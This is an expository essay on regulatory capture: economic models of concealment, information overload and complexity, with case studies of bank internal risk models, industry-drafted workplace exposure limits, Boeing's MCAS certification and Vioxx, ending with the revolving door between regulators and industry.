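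The firm has either good or poor technology and knows which. Congress sees the firm's costs, but it can't tell whether high costs come from poor technology or from lack of effort. The agency has more time and expertise than Congress, and with some probability it learns which technology the firm has. Otherwise it finds nothing. The agency's evidence is hard, meaning that Congress can check it, so the agency can show the evidence or claim that its search failed, but it can't make evidence up.

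A firm with good technology gains if Congress stays ignorant. When Congress knows the technology is good, it pays the firm just enough to cover its costs and effort. When Congress doesn't know, it has to offer terms that a firm with poor technology could accept, and a firm with good technology can meet those terms with less effort. The gain is

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

Here e is the effort that Congress's terms require from a firm with poor technology, ψ(e) is what that effort costs the firm's managers, and Δβ is the effort that good technology saves. Suppose effort costs e²/2 and good technology saves 2 units of it. A firm with good technology then gains 50 − 32 = 18 by concealing it if the terms require 10 units, but only 18 − 8 = 10 if they require 6. Congress can therefore make concealment less valuable by asking for less effort, though it then pays for a less efficient firm.

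The firm can offer the agency a share of the gain in return for silence. Besides bribes, Laffont and Tirole list jobs after government, personal friendships, contributions to politicians who have power over the agency, and not criticising the agency in public. Some of the value is lost because bribery is legally risky, officials prefer cash to benefits such as dinners, and many of them dislike betraying the public. Each dollar of benefit to the agency therefore costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ measures the loss.

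Congress can respond by paying the agency more when it produces evidence. Let s₁ be the agency's income if it discloses evidence that would cost the firm money, and s₀ its income if it reports nothing. To make up for what the agency would lose by staying silent, the firm has to spend (1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀). If G is the firm's gain from concealment, silence isn't worth buying when

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ G

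The reward s₁ − s₀ must therefore be at least G/(1 + λ), and Congress pays no more than that because the money comes from taxes.

The same inequality applies to evidence about a hazard. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency might find proof that a solvent damages the liver, and that the resulting limit would cost its maker 500 million dollars. If each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the maker 5 dollars, the maker can offer at most 500/5 = 100 million dollars of benefit, so the agency's reward for disclosure must be at least 100 million. If the reward were only 90 million, the maker could match it by spending 450 million and still be 50 million better off.

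The reward is less wasteful than it seems, because the officials who receive it are part of society. In the model, the only loss comes from raising the money, since taxes discourage some useful activity. Laffont and Tirole put this loss at about 30 cents per dollar in the United States, or 30 million dollars for a reward of 100 million, and Congress pays only when the agency finds something. Even so, a legislature would probably not give a few toxicologists 100 million dollars for a report.

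If Congress can't pay a reward, the left side of the inequality is zero, and the agency will disclose only if the firm has nothing to gain from concealment. Congress must then write rules under which the evidence makes no difference to the firm, or accept that the agency will hide the evidence and leave Congress knowing no more than it would without an agency. A small reward helps only a little. If the reward were capped at $1 million, Congress could rely on the agency only when no more than $5 million was at stake.

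Congress could also try to raise λ, for example by policing gifts and later employment. A reward of 1 million dollars would protect the evidence about the solvent if each dollar of benefit to the official cost the maker 500 dollars. A cost that high is plausible for some officials, who would not hide proof of liver damage for any sum. The model therefore doesn't imply that every badly paid regulator can be bribed. The risk to Congress depends on how many of its officials would refuse, which it may not know.

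### Rules that leave less to report

In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress usually combines rewards for the agency with less discretion, meaning that Congress's decisions depend less on what the agency reports. In their main case, Congress gives firms weaker incentives to cut costs, through contracts closer to one that repays whatever the firm spends. The firm then gains less from the agency's silence, so Congress can pay the agency a smaller reward.

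A second case in the paper is a firm that serves two groups of customers, one cheaper to serve than the other. Only the firm and its customers know which group is cheaper, and the expensive group would pay the firm to lie about it. If the difference in cost is small enough, the best policy is to charge both groups the same price and stop asking which is cheaper to serve.

If an agency set a separate limit on solvent vapour for each factory, based on how well that factory could control its fumes, every owner would gain from hiding what their factory could do. A single limit removes most of that gain, but it will be too strict for some factories and too loose for others. Crude rules like this protect officials from having to rely on the industry for information, though they may look like the work of officials who don't understand it.

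Congress can go further and bar firms with poor technology from operating. A firm with good technology then has no one to imitate, so it gains nothing from concealment. This also shuts out some firms that would have been worth keeping, so it makes sense only where society can do without them.

In the main version of the model, Congress sets rewards and rules so that the firm never gains by paying the agency. An investigator would find no bribes, but the public would still pay for the rewards and be harmed by the blunt rules. Laffont and Tirole therefore call actual collusion the tip of the iceberg. The firm with good technology also ends up worse off than if it had been unable to influence anyone, because Congress has cut the firm's gains in advance. Carpenter and Moss would not count any of this as capture, because their definition requires the industry to act. A search for captured agencies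 could therefore miss much of the harm from the threat of capture.

### Who gains from silence

In Becker's account, pressure groups compete, and a group's influence depends on how hard it pushes. Laffont and Tirole found that influence also depends on what the group wants. An agency that can hide evidence but not forge it can help a group only by withholding evidence. Groups that want the truth to come out don't have to pay the agency, because Congress already rewards disclosure, and groups that want a false finding can't buy one. Only groups that benefit from ignorance have a reason to pay. Laffont and Tirole kept this result in the published version of their paper (1991).

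Their example is a factory whose smoke bothers the people living nearby. Congress sets a lower output for a firm with poor technology when it is unsure of the technology than when it has proof, and lower output means less smoke. The residents therefore gain if the agency hides proof that the technology is poor, while the firm gains if the agency hides proof that it is good. Both prefer an uninformed Congress, even though they are opponents.

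Oddly, the better the residents organise, the more profit the firm may make. To reduce what the residents gain from silence, Congress brings the output it sets without proof closer to the output it would set with proof. The higher output makes it worth demanding more effort, which raises what a firm with good technology gains from silence. This result depends on Congress needing the firm to stay open. If Congress can close the firm, stronger residents may lead it to do so.

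If the factory can clean its smoke without producing less, the residents lose this kind of influence. They want Congress to have the evidence, because an uninformed Congress would require less cleaning. The firm's customers are in the same position because they want high output. Customers might still have to pay if the agency threatened to hide evidence that helped them. The threat isn't credible in a single case, since the agency would lose its reward by hiding the evidence, but an agency that handled hundreds of cases might build a reputation for carrying out such threats.

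Who gains when a hazard-defining body hides evidence depends largely on the rule that applies when there is no evidence. If a solvent is legal until someone proves it harmful, its maker benefits when the agency hides proof of harm. If the solvent is illegal until someone proves it safe, the maker of a substitute benefits when the agency hides proof of safety. Switching from the first rule to the second would therefore transfer the incentive to buy the agency's silence to the substitute's maker rather than remove it, and would change the likely mistake from a missed danger to a needless ban.

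The rewards also depend on hard evidence, which hazard-defining bodies often lack. Two competent pathologists may disagree about whether a slide of liver tissue shows damage. An agency that earned 100 million dollars for finding damage would find it on more slides. Laffont and Tirole suggest that when nobody can check the evidence, it may sometimes be best to let the people whom a lie would hurt pay for the truth. They show this only for a firm with two groups of customers, where the group that is cheaper to serve knows the facts and can pay the firm to report them. Workers who breathe a solvent seldom know the facts or have the means to pay for a report.

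### Too much to read

Companies can also keep a regulator from understanding an issue by giving it too much information, which the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture. In the 1970s, reformers in the United States fought to open administrative decisions to the public, and Congress passed laws on open records and public participation. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that these reforms had the largely unexpected effect of requiring an agency writing a rule to consider everything anyone submits, with no limit on the amount.

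Appeal courts limit the number of pages in a brief and sometimes the size of the type, so lawyers have to work out what matters before they file. A company that writes to an agency during rule-making faces no such limit, and the agency has to read whatever it sends. The company also has reason to send more than it needs to, because court rulings reward participants for putting every argument on the record.

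Suppose a company submits 10,000 pages on its solvent. At 30 pages an hour, one person would need 333 hours to read them, or a little over eight weeks of full-time work. If the public has 60 days to comment, a campaign group with one toxicologist would have almost no time left to reply. It would also have to persuade its donors to fund this work, which is hard when the dispute is about something as technical as the calibration of an air sampler.

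Such groups may give up, sometimes in the middle of a rule-making. When they leave, their side loses support, and the agency loses their help in identifying which of a company's claims are weak or irrelevant. The agency then has to do this work alone, while facing a company that can afford to sue if it disagrees with the answer. Officials may be relieved to let the industry draft the text, since that is the quickest way to get a rule that survives a challenge.

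None of this requires corrupt or gullible officials. In Stigler's theory, and in Laffont and Tirole's, the industry can't capture an official who wants nothing from it, but in Wagner's account, even officials determined to resist can lose because they run out of time. The companies don't need bad motives either. Each lawyer may add another appendix just to be safe, and the agency will still be overwhelmed. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, since nobody intended it, but the resulting rule could be just as bad.

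The complaint is older than the reforms Wagner criticises. In 1960 James Landis, reporting to the president-elect on the regulatory agencies, described a "machine-gun" effect on their staff. Wagner concentrates on the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules on pollution and toxic substances, and finds that threats to challenge the substance of these rules in court come mostly from industry. Drawing on her study with Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of rules on hazardous air pollutants, she concludes that this one-sided pressure probably affects at least some choices in the final rules.

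That conclusion is rightly cautious. Companies know more about their own plants than anyone else, so they would submit most of the material even if every page were useful. To show information capture, one would need to know that the agency received more material than it could assess and that the rule would otherwise have been different. Wagner gives good reasons to expect both, but the records of who took part can't establish them on their own.

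Her remedies include having courts defer more to an agency's decision when opposing groups have taken an active part in it. She would also let officials draft a rule before any interest group could influence it or threaten to sue, and she would set companies against one another so that each exposed the others' weak claims. Page limits would be the simplest remedy, but a company limited to 50 pages could leave out the one study that shows liver damage and blame the limit.

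### Complexity and what an agency can find out for itself

An agency could receive short, honest submissions and still be unable to judge them. The political scientist Nolan McCarty came to this problem while studying the financial crisis with Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal. In a working paper, he argued formally that policy tends to favour the regulated industry where policymaking is complex (summarised in McCarty 2011).

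In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, McCarty models a legislature that must decide whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. Outside evaluators of AI systems are in a similar position when they can examine only what the developer shows them.

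A simple example, which is not McCarty's own model, shows why this favours the firm. Suppose an agency wants workers' exposure to a vapour to be 20 units, and the industry has a scheme that would reliably produce 30. The agency could write its own rule, which would be right on average but might miss in either direction. If the agency weighs a miss by its square, the industry's scheme, which misses by 10, has a weight of 10² = 100. For a simple process, the agency's own rule would miss by 5 units, a weight of 25, so the agency writes the rule itself. For a complicated process, its rule would miss by 15, a weight of 225, so it accepts the industry's scheme.

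The agency has acted sensibly and nobody has deceived it, yet the outcome has moved 10 units in the industry's direction. If the industry knew how uncertain the agency was, it could have proposed a scheme nearly 15 units from the target, and the agency would still have accepted it. Companies can therefore profit from complexity, so they have a reason to make their processes and products harder to understand than necessary.

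An agency does better with more capacity, by which McCarty means the ability to do its own analysis. If the agency hired chemists who cut its likely mistake from 15 units to 8, its loss from writing its own rule would be 64, and it would reject the industry's scheme. To win acceptance, the industry would then have to propose something within 8 units of the target. The chemists would therefore improve the result even if the agency adopted the industry's proposal instead of its own rule.

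*Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), McCarty's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's collection, applies this concern to the reforms after the financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks, separate commercial from investment banking or restrict the products banks could sell. Their opponents thought this would be futile or harmful. The Dodd-Frank Act took a middle course, keeping the industry's basic structure but giving regulators more capacity and power to monitor it. If complexity is the problem, simplifying the industry addresses it directly, while the middle course works only if regulators' knowledge keeps up with the banks'.

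More money may not get an agency all the information it needs. It can hire chemists to test a solvent, but it can't easily learn what would happen in a factory that runs differently from every existing one. If it learns only by watching companies, they partly control what it learns. A company may not try a safer practice if it expects the agency to make that practice compulsory. This dependence would remain even if officials neither liked nor admired the people they regulated, so it differs from trust based on shared identity or status.

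### Whether some influence is worth having

Regulators need the industry's knowledge, even though relying on it puts them at risk of capture. Companies have to spend money to produce and present that knowledge, and they may not bother if officials are certain to ignore them. *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) presents a model in which some openness to capture can therefore benefit the public.

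Tai treats capture as a change in an official's preferences caused by industry spending. Some of this spending also produces information that makes the effects of a policy less uncertain. A political leader would like officials who are immune to industry influence, but an industry with no hope of influencing them has less reason to pay for the information. Tai concludes that the leader often does better with an official who is open to influence that comes with information and who starts out more hostile to the industry than the leader is.

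The vapour example shows how this works, again with invented numbers. Without help from the industry, the official's rule might miss by 15 units, for a loss of 225 (the error squared). An industry study would cut the error to 5 units but also persuade the official to aim 8 units too high. The total loss would be 25 + 64 = 89, so the government is better off with a biased official and the study than with an unbiased official and no study. If it appoints someone who begins by aiming 8 units too low, the two biases cancel and the loss falls to 25. If the industry buys the official dinners instead of providing a study, an official who began neutral still aims 8 units too high but learns nothing, and the loss rises to 289.

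With these figures, the defence of capture holds as long as the study moves the official by less than about 14 units. Beyond that, the harm from persuasion exceeds the benefit of better information. A hostile official also helps the government only if the industry responds with a study. Without one, the official aims 8 units too low and may miss by another 15, which also gives the government a loss of 289. The government is therefore relying on the industry to pay for the study rather than accept that rule.

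Real regulators would have trouble meeting the model's conditions. Officials have to be open to influence from studies but not from gifts such as dinners, and they have to be able to tell an informative study from a misleading one. In hazard regulation, the second condition is often the problem. A company may pay for six studies and submit only the two that found no liver damage, which leaves the official as wrong as before but more confident. A 10,000-page submission may reduce uncertainty only for people who have time to read it, which is the problem Wagner describes.

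Someone must also choose a suitably hostile official. Tai gives this job to a political leader and judges the result by that leader's own preferences. If the industry has already influenced the leader, or has a say in appointments, it will try to get an official who is open to persuasion but not initially hostile. Tai illustrates the logic by comparing two rule-makings at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, but two cases can't show how often agencies gain more from the information than they lose through the influence.

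The defence therefore seems strongest where outsiders can check what the industry submits. An agency might reasonably listen to a company that offers measurements any laboratory can repeat. It has much less reason to accept the company's influence in exchange for data from equipment that only the company can inspect, as happens when banks or manufacturers measure their own hazards.

In a related model, *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai 2025) shows that an agency can be useful because it keeps information from political leaders or keeps them from acting on it. This challenges the usual rationale, found in Laffont and Tirole's model, that an agency exists to inform Congress. An agency can be useful in Tai's way when an outside group supplies the crucial facts and the agency's preferences make that group work harder on its evidence than it would for the leaders. Tai suggests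 that such agencies could reduce capture aimed at elected politicians. If so, secrecy between an agency and its political superiors doesn't always serve the industry, though a captured agency would presumably justify its secrecy in the same way.

### Conditions for influence through information

Every version of this mechanism requires that whoever defines the hazard needs facts that the affected group holds or can produce much more cheaply than anyone else. The facts must also be able to change the definition. If one fixed limit applies whatever the evidence shows, nobody gains much by hiding evidence or supplying it. The other conditions depend on how the group uses its advantage:

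- To buy silence, the group must benefit from what happens when the evidence is missing. Someone who has the evidence must be able to hide it without others finding it independently, and the group must be able to offer that person more than disclosure would bring, including the value of a clear conscience.
- Flooding works when the people who define the hazard have to consider whatever arrives but lack the time to assess it. Opponents who could sort the material for them must be absent or unable to keep up.
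- Complexity favours the group when the people who define the hazard would make larger mistakes on their own than by accepting the group's answer. They need not be corrupt or overworked, but they must lack an independent way to test that answer.

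## Hazard measurements supplied by the regulated: bank risk, workplace chemicals, aircraft and drugs

A rule can protect people less without a change in wording if the companies it regulates supply the measurements that determine what it requires. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency finds evidence and may hide it. When a company does the measuring, the agency may never have accurate evidence to hide, so nobody needs to bribe it. The company also avoids a public fight over the rule, because the rule doesn't change.

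### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, required capital equal to 8 per cent of an ordinary company loan, however shaky the company was. Banks therefore had a reason to pick riskier borrowers, who paid more interest and needed no extra capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks replace this flat charge with one based on their own internal models. The bank's model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a standard formula converts the probability into a risk weight. Then:

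required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount of the loan

Regulators fixed the formula and the 8 per cent, but the bank supplied the probability.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives figures that show how much a small change in the estimated default probability affects required capital. If a borrower's default probability is 0.49 per cent, the risk weight on an unsecured loan is 73 per cent, so a loan of 100 million euros requires 0.08 × 0.73 × 100 = 5.84 million euros of capital. If the bank reports 0.38 per cent instead, the risk weight falls to 65 per cent and the requirement to 5.2 million. The original 5.84 million would then support about 112 million euros of such loans. A supervisor would struggle to notice the difference, because among 1,000 similar borrowers it amounts to about four expected defaults a year instead of five, and chance alone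 could easily move the number by two.

Behn and colleagues looked for this kind of underreporting in the German central bank's register of loans of at least 1.5 million euros, from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had applied to use internal models. The supervisor approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others. The bank reported default probabilities for both groups. Some firms had loans of each kind from different banks, so both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year.

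For the same firm in the same year, banks' default estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower on loans where the estimates affected capital requirements. Defaults on these loans exceeded the estimates every year, even when the economy was recovering. For loans still under the flat charge, the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

The errors were largest for the borrowers that the banks rated safest:

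| Default probability the bank reported | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per 100 euros lent, using reported probabilities | Capital per 100 euros lent, using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the required capital by 34.7 billion euros, or 76 per cent, according to a rough calculation that covers only the unsecured part of the loans. The 45 banks also increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. They were the largest banks, because smaller ones couldn't afford the risk-management systems that the supervisor demanded. The reform therefore also gave big firms an advantage that newcomers could not easily share.

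Some of this underestimation could have been unintentional. If firms tend to borrow from whichever bank's model gives them the lowest risk estimate, the estimates on new loans will be too low. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, but they doubt it is the whole explanation. The banks charged more interest on the loans under internal models, 8.8 per cent on average against 7.9 per cent, which suggests they knew these loans were at least as risky. Estimates for the same firm were also lower at banks with little capital to spare, which had the most to gain. The interest rates are the better evidence of intent, though they come from a small part of the sample and the researchers had to infer them from repayments.

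The supervisor required banks to have used a model internally for at least three years, approved each model and made the banks check it annually. But it had to examine hundreds of models one at a time, and each contained too few defaults to prove a bias. It also didn't see the interest rates. When a portfolio switched, banks didn't cut their estimates for existing loans, which would have drawn attention. The low estimates came mainly with new loans. Behn and colleagues find the evidence consistent with either a captured supervisor or a naive one. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent and action by the industry, so it doesn't depend on which the supervisor was.

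Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar bias among American banks. US banks often share large loans, and regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability. They compared the estimates that 15 banks gave for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013, using the median estimate for each loan as the benchmark. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities. The gap between a low-capital and a high-capital bank reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by a third.

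The link between a bank's capital and the defaults it expected remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as a general caution that could lead a bank to hold more capital and expect more defaults without any gaming. The estimates of low-capital banks were also worse at explaining the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks left out information they used when setting prices. The 2018 published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, keeps both results. Some of the banks were still on a trial run in which the estimates did not yet determine their capital, so their motive for gaming was a little less direct.

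The two studies found the largest bias in different kinds of loans. In Germany it was in loans to the safest borrowers, where the formula is steepest and a small change in the estimate saves the most capital. In the United States it was in loans to riskier borrowers, where the formula is flatter and a bank needs a larger change to save the same amount. Each study interprets its pattern as a sign of gaming, but if gaming can explain both patterns, neither is strong evidence of it. The link between bias and scarce capital, which appears in both countries, is more convincing.

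The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) net capital rule required a securities firm to hold more liquid assets than it owed, after deducting a set percentage from the value of each security in case its price fell. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks calculate these deductions with their own internal models, in exchange for new powers to oversee their parent companies. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, writes that these powers went "essentially unused". The SEC's inspector general reported in 2008 that Bear Stearns had met its capital requirement up to its collapse, and that SEC staff had noticed its concentration in mortgage securities but had not acted to limit it.

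The rule may deserve less blame than it usually gets, since some investment banks had borrowed just as heavily in the late 1990s. The SEC also had a warning about Bear Stearns that didn't depend on the firm's capital figure. Its failure to act could reflect deference, a shortage of staff or doubt about its authority over a voluntary programme, and the capital figure isn't enough to tell which.

### Workplace limits drafted by the manufacturers

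A threshold limit value is a concentration of a substance in workplace air that supposedly leaves nearly all workers unharmed, even if they breathe it every working day. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) has issued these limits since 1946. Despite its name, the ACGIH is a private association, and volunteers set the limits. After Congress passed a workplace-safety law in 1970, almost all of the ACGIH's 1968 list became enforceable federal standards. Many other countries also relied on the limits.

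Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, examined the documents that ACGIH published to justify its limits. They judged that unpublished company material had been important for 89 substances and the only basis for another 15, a total of 104 out of fewer than 600. They acknowledged that the count involved judgement and that other experts would produce slightly different lists. They looked for the unpublished material in government files, at ACGIH and at the companies, but found far less than half of it.

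Company employees also drafted the justifications for limits on their own employers' products. In the 1970s the committee gave a Dow Chemical toxicologist primary responsibility for vinyl chloride, chloroform and many other Dow products, and gave a DuPont hygienist the same responsibility for DuPont's products. ACGIH listed both men as consultants who did not officially vote.

The published summaries could leave out a good deal. For dicyclopentadienyl iron, ACGIH cited a DuPont study in which none of the six rats died, but did not mention that the study also found atrophied testicles in all six. Castleman and Ziem, who obtained the study from DuPont, could not establish whether the committee knew of this finding.

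A company's assurance could quickly change a limit, as happened with two lead compounds used in petrol. In January 1968 the committee announced that it was considering lower limits for both. On 1 April a DuPont employee reported that workers exposed to more than the existing limit had, on average, urinary lead not significantly above a high normal level. The committee met over the next two days and raised both limits. Castleman and Ziem found no written copy of the report and concluded that it was probably a telephone call.

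A lack of money and data explains much of this. Before 1971 the United States had no federal regulation of hazards in general industry, and most of the existing data came from companies, which had no duty to share it. Even in the 1980s the committee's budget was $30,000 a year, mostly for travel and hotels. Its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, complained in 1969 that the chemical industry gave him too little data on new substances. German experts who reviewed their own country's list, which had started from ACGIH's, found that fewer than a tenth of the limits had enough support from animal tests and workplace experience, so weak evidence was normal whether or not a company had supplied it.

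The count of 104 shows that the committee depended on companies, but not that this dependence made its limits looser. Testing that would require comparing these limits with others set on independent evidence. The best sign of bias is a letter from Hervey Elkins, a state health official who left the committee in 1975. He wrote that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than the levels at which their own plants took action.

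ACGIH replied that the full committee approved every limit and was collectively responsible. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, answered that a meeting could cover 20 to 30 substances, far more than unpaid members could check. By their hostile account, ACGIH then replaced its citations to unpublished company material with citations to published work, without reviewing the limits based on the old material. Members who suspected they had a conflict of interest were supposed to discuss it with the chairman, and the public would not hear of it.

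A former chairman defended the limits by claiming that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious harm at or below them. Castleman and Ziem pointed to reviews that had found health effects at or below many of the limits, including effects reported in articles that ACGIH itself cited. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) calls for limits based on peer-reviewed literature and "robust data summaries", and for a process free of conflicts of interest. This should exclude telephone calls as evidence, but a company can still choose which of its studies to publish.

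That choice was at issue when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) revised its limit of 52 micrograms per cubic metre for hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. According to *Shiny Science*, a news report on the dispute, a study that chromium manufacturers commissioned in 1998 found a significantly higher risk of lung cancer at just over 1 microgram, and critics accused the industry of knowingly withholding such data from OSHA. Three trade associations did tell OSHA about a different study, but it had only three lung cancer deaths and followed most of its workers for too short a time. Michaels and colleagues (2006) criticise that study in *Selected science* for its low statistical power. Some of the critics belonged to Public Citizen, a campaign group that had sued OSHA for a stricter limit, so they were not neutral either.

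### How Boeing graded a software failure

Aircraft manufacturers grade the possible failures of each system by how bad the result would be. In the American scheme, a "major" failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one no more than once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion. No single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophe. The grade therefore determines how many sensors and backups a system needs, much as a default probability determines how much capital a bank needs.

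The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That rating allowed Boeing to let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one of the plane's sensors activated MCAS repeatedly, and 346 people died in the crashes.

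Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure behind it, which would also have set off several cockpit alarms. The tests therefore did not measure how pilots respond to many confusing signals at once, as the crews of the two flights had to.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have challenged the grade, but it delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees whom it authorised to act on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined this arrangement in its 2020 report on the 737 MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that in a 2012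 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Some of the authorised employees knew about the test but did not tell the FAA.

Honest error played a part, as other manufacturers made similar assumptions about pilots and the FAA's guidance endorsed them. The FAA was also badly organised. Its flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of its key certification engineers did not. Error and poor organisation don't explain what the House committee says happened at a Boeing meeting in 2013, however. Employees there worried that if they presented MCAS as a new function, the FAA might demand more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an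 older system, and an employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training, having promised one airline a discount of a million dollars per plane if pilots needed time in a simulator.

The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, which is harsher on delegation than some other reviews. Earlier in 2020, an expert panel appointed by the Transportation Department had concluded that the system was generally sound. Some delegation is probably unavoidable, since the FAA could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. The more specific problem is that the people who were supposed to report bad news to the FAA depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions.

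### Vioxx and the case against assuming capture

The painkiller Vioxx looks at first like another example. The US drug regulator, the FDA, approved it in 1999 based on trials that the manufacturer, Merck, had run, as is the case for most drugs. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found that those taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The FDA did not get a warning onto the label until 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist then told the Senate that his own agency had failed the public, and many people concluded that the industry had captured it.

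Heims and Moxon tested that conclusion in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture* (2024). They worked out what each supposed form of industry influence would have looked like in practice and compared this with what the FDA did. They did not find support for the usual claim of capture. This matters because Vioxx seemed a likely example, with a powerful company, a slow regulator and many injured patients.

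One innocent reason for the delay is that the trial in 2000 was ambiguous. It compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so its result could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which was wrong or at least badly incomplete, but the trial alone could not refute it. Another reason is that the FDA could not simply order a new warning or a new safety trial for a drug already on sale, and had to negotiate the wording of the label with Merck. Congress gave the agency stronger powers in 2007.

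The FDA could also check more than the other regulators. It received detailed trial data, and its reviewers knew of three heart attacks among Vioxx patients that the published article on the trial had left out. Merck influenced the measurement earlier, by deciding which trials to run. It had designed the large trial to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, and the evidence about heart risk was a by-product. Even skilled reviewers with complete data can't get a direct answer to a question that a trial wasn't designed to test.

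A negative finding of this kind can't exclude influence that left no trace, such as a reviewer's reluctance to quarrel with a company. But anyone who alleges such influence still has to produce evidence, and the harm to patients isn't evidence of how the decision was made. The same caution applies to the two crashes and to Bear Stearns. The case for influence at Boeing rests on the 2013 meeting and the test result that did not reach the FAA, and it would be much weaker if the only evidence were a wrong grade and two crashes.

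### Conditions for influence through measurement

For a group to change what a hazard rule does without changing the rule, the following conditions matter most:

- The rule depends on a number or a grade, and the group produces it or controls the plant, records or equipment that anyone else would need to produce it.
- One answer is worth more to the group than another, and the people doing the measuring share in the gain or fear the consequences of a costly answer.
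- The measurement leaves room for judgement, so that a favourable figure looks like an ordinary one. A default probability of 0.38 per cent is no more suspicious than one of 0.49.
- The outcomes that would expose a wrong figure are rare, slow to appear or hard to trace back to it.
- The people who apply the rule don't see a second measurement by someone with other interests, or one that the group made for its own use. German banks' interest rates, chemical companies' in-house exposure levels and Boeing's simulator test were all measurements of this second kind.

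## Movement of staff between regulator and industry

Boeing paid the salaries of the employees who certified its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. An official on the public payroll isn't paid by a company, but may have come from one or hope to work for one later. People call this movement of staff between a regulator and its industry the revolving door. Companies can offer later jobs in return for favours, and Laffont and Tirole included such jobs among the ways to induce an agency to stay silent. But the revolving door could also make officials stricter, or leave their decisions unchanged.

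### Four accounts of the revolving door

In the most familiar account, an official goes easy on a company in exchange for a later job there. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a company might prefer this to a bribe. Bribes have to stay secret, so officials can't easily tell whether the company keeps its promises. Hiring is public, so whenever a company hires a former official who was lenient, those still at the agency can see that leniency can lead to a job, and nobody has to make an explicit offer.

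If the job comes with shares, the official may even gain when the company takes more risk. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, writes the value of the future job as

max(αV − K, 0)

Here V is the value of the company, α the share of it the official would receive, and K the pay the official would give up by leaving government. Suppose K is 200,000 dollars and the shares will certainly be worth 250,000. The official gains 50,000 by moving. Suppose instead that the company takes a gamble that leaves the shares equally likely to be worth 100,000 or 400,000. Their average value is still 250,000, but the official can stay in government if the gamble fails and gains 200,000 if it succeeds, so the expected gain rises to 100,000. This calculation is theoretical and leaves out the damage to an official's reputation if the company collapses.

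Officials might instead impress employers by being good at their work. A company accused of fraud wants to hire the lawyer who would have been hardest to beat, so an official who hopes to be hired may pursue cases more aggressively. Knowledge of the rules is also worth more when the rules are complicated, which gives officials a reason to complicate them. But complicated rules aren't necessarily strict, and in McCarty's model complexity makes an agency more dependent on the industry.

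Officials who come from the industry may bring loyalty to old colleagues or a belief that its usual practices are safe enough. Companies may hire former officials simply because few other people understand the subject.

| Account | While the official is at the agency | After a move to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency in return for a job | Softer on likely employers than on other companies, especially when they are hiring | Lenient officials get the jobs, and the company loses its friend at the agency |
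| Display of expertise | Stricter or more accurate, or in favour of more complicated rules | Tough or accurate officials get the jobs |
| Ties from earlier work | Softer on former employers and colleagues from the start, whether or not they are hiring | No link between past leniency and who gets the jobs |
| Recruitment of scarce skill | No softer on likely employers than on anyone else | The company gets better at whatever the official knows about |

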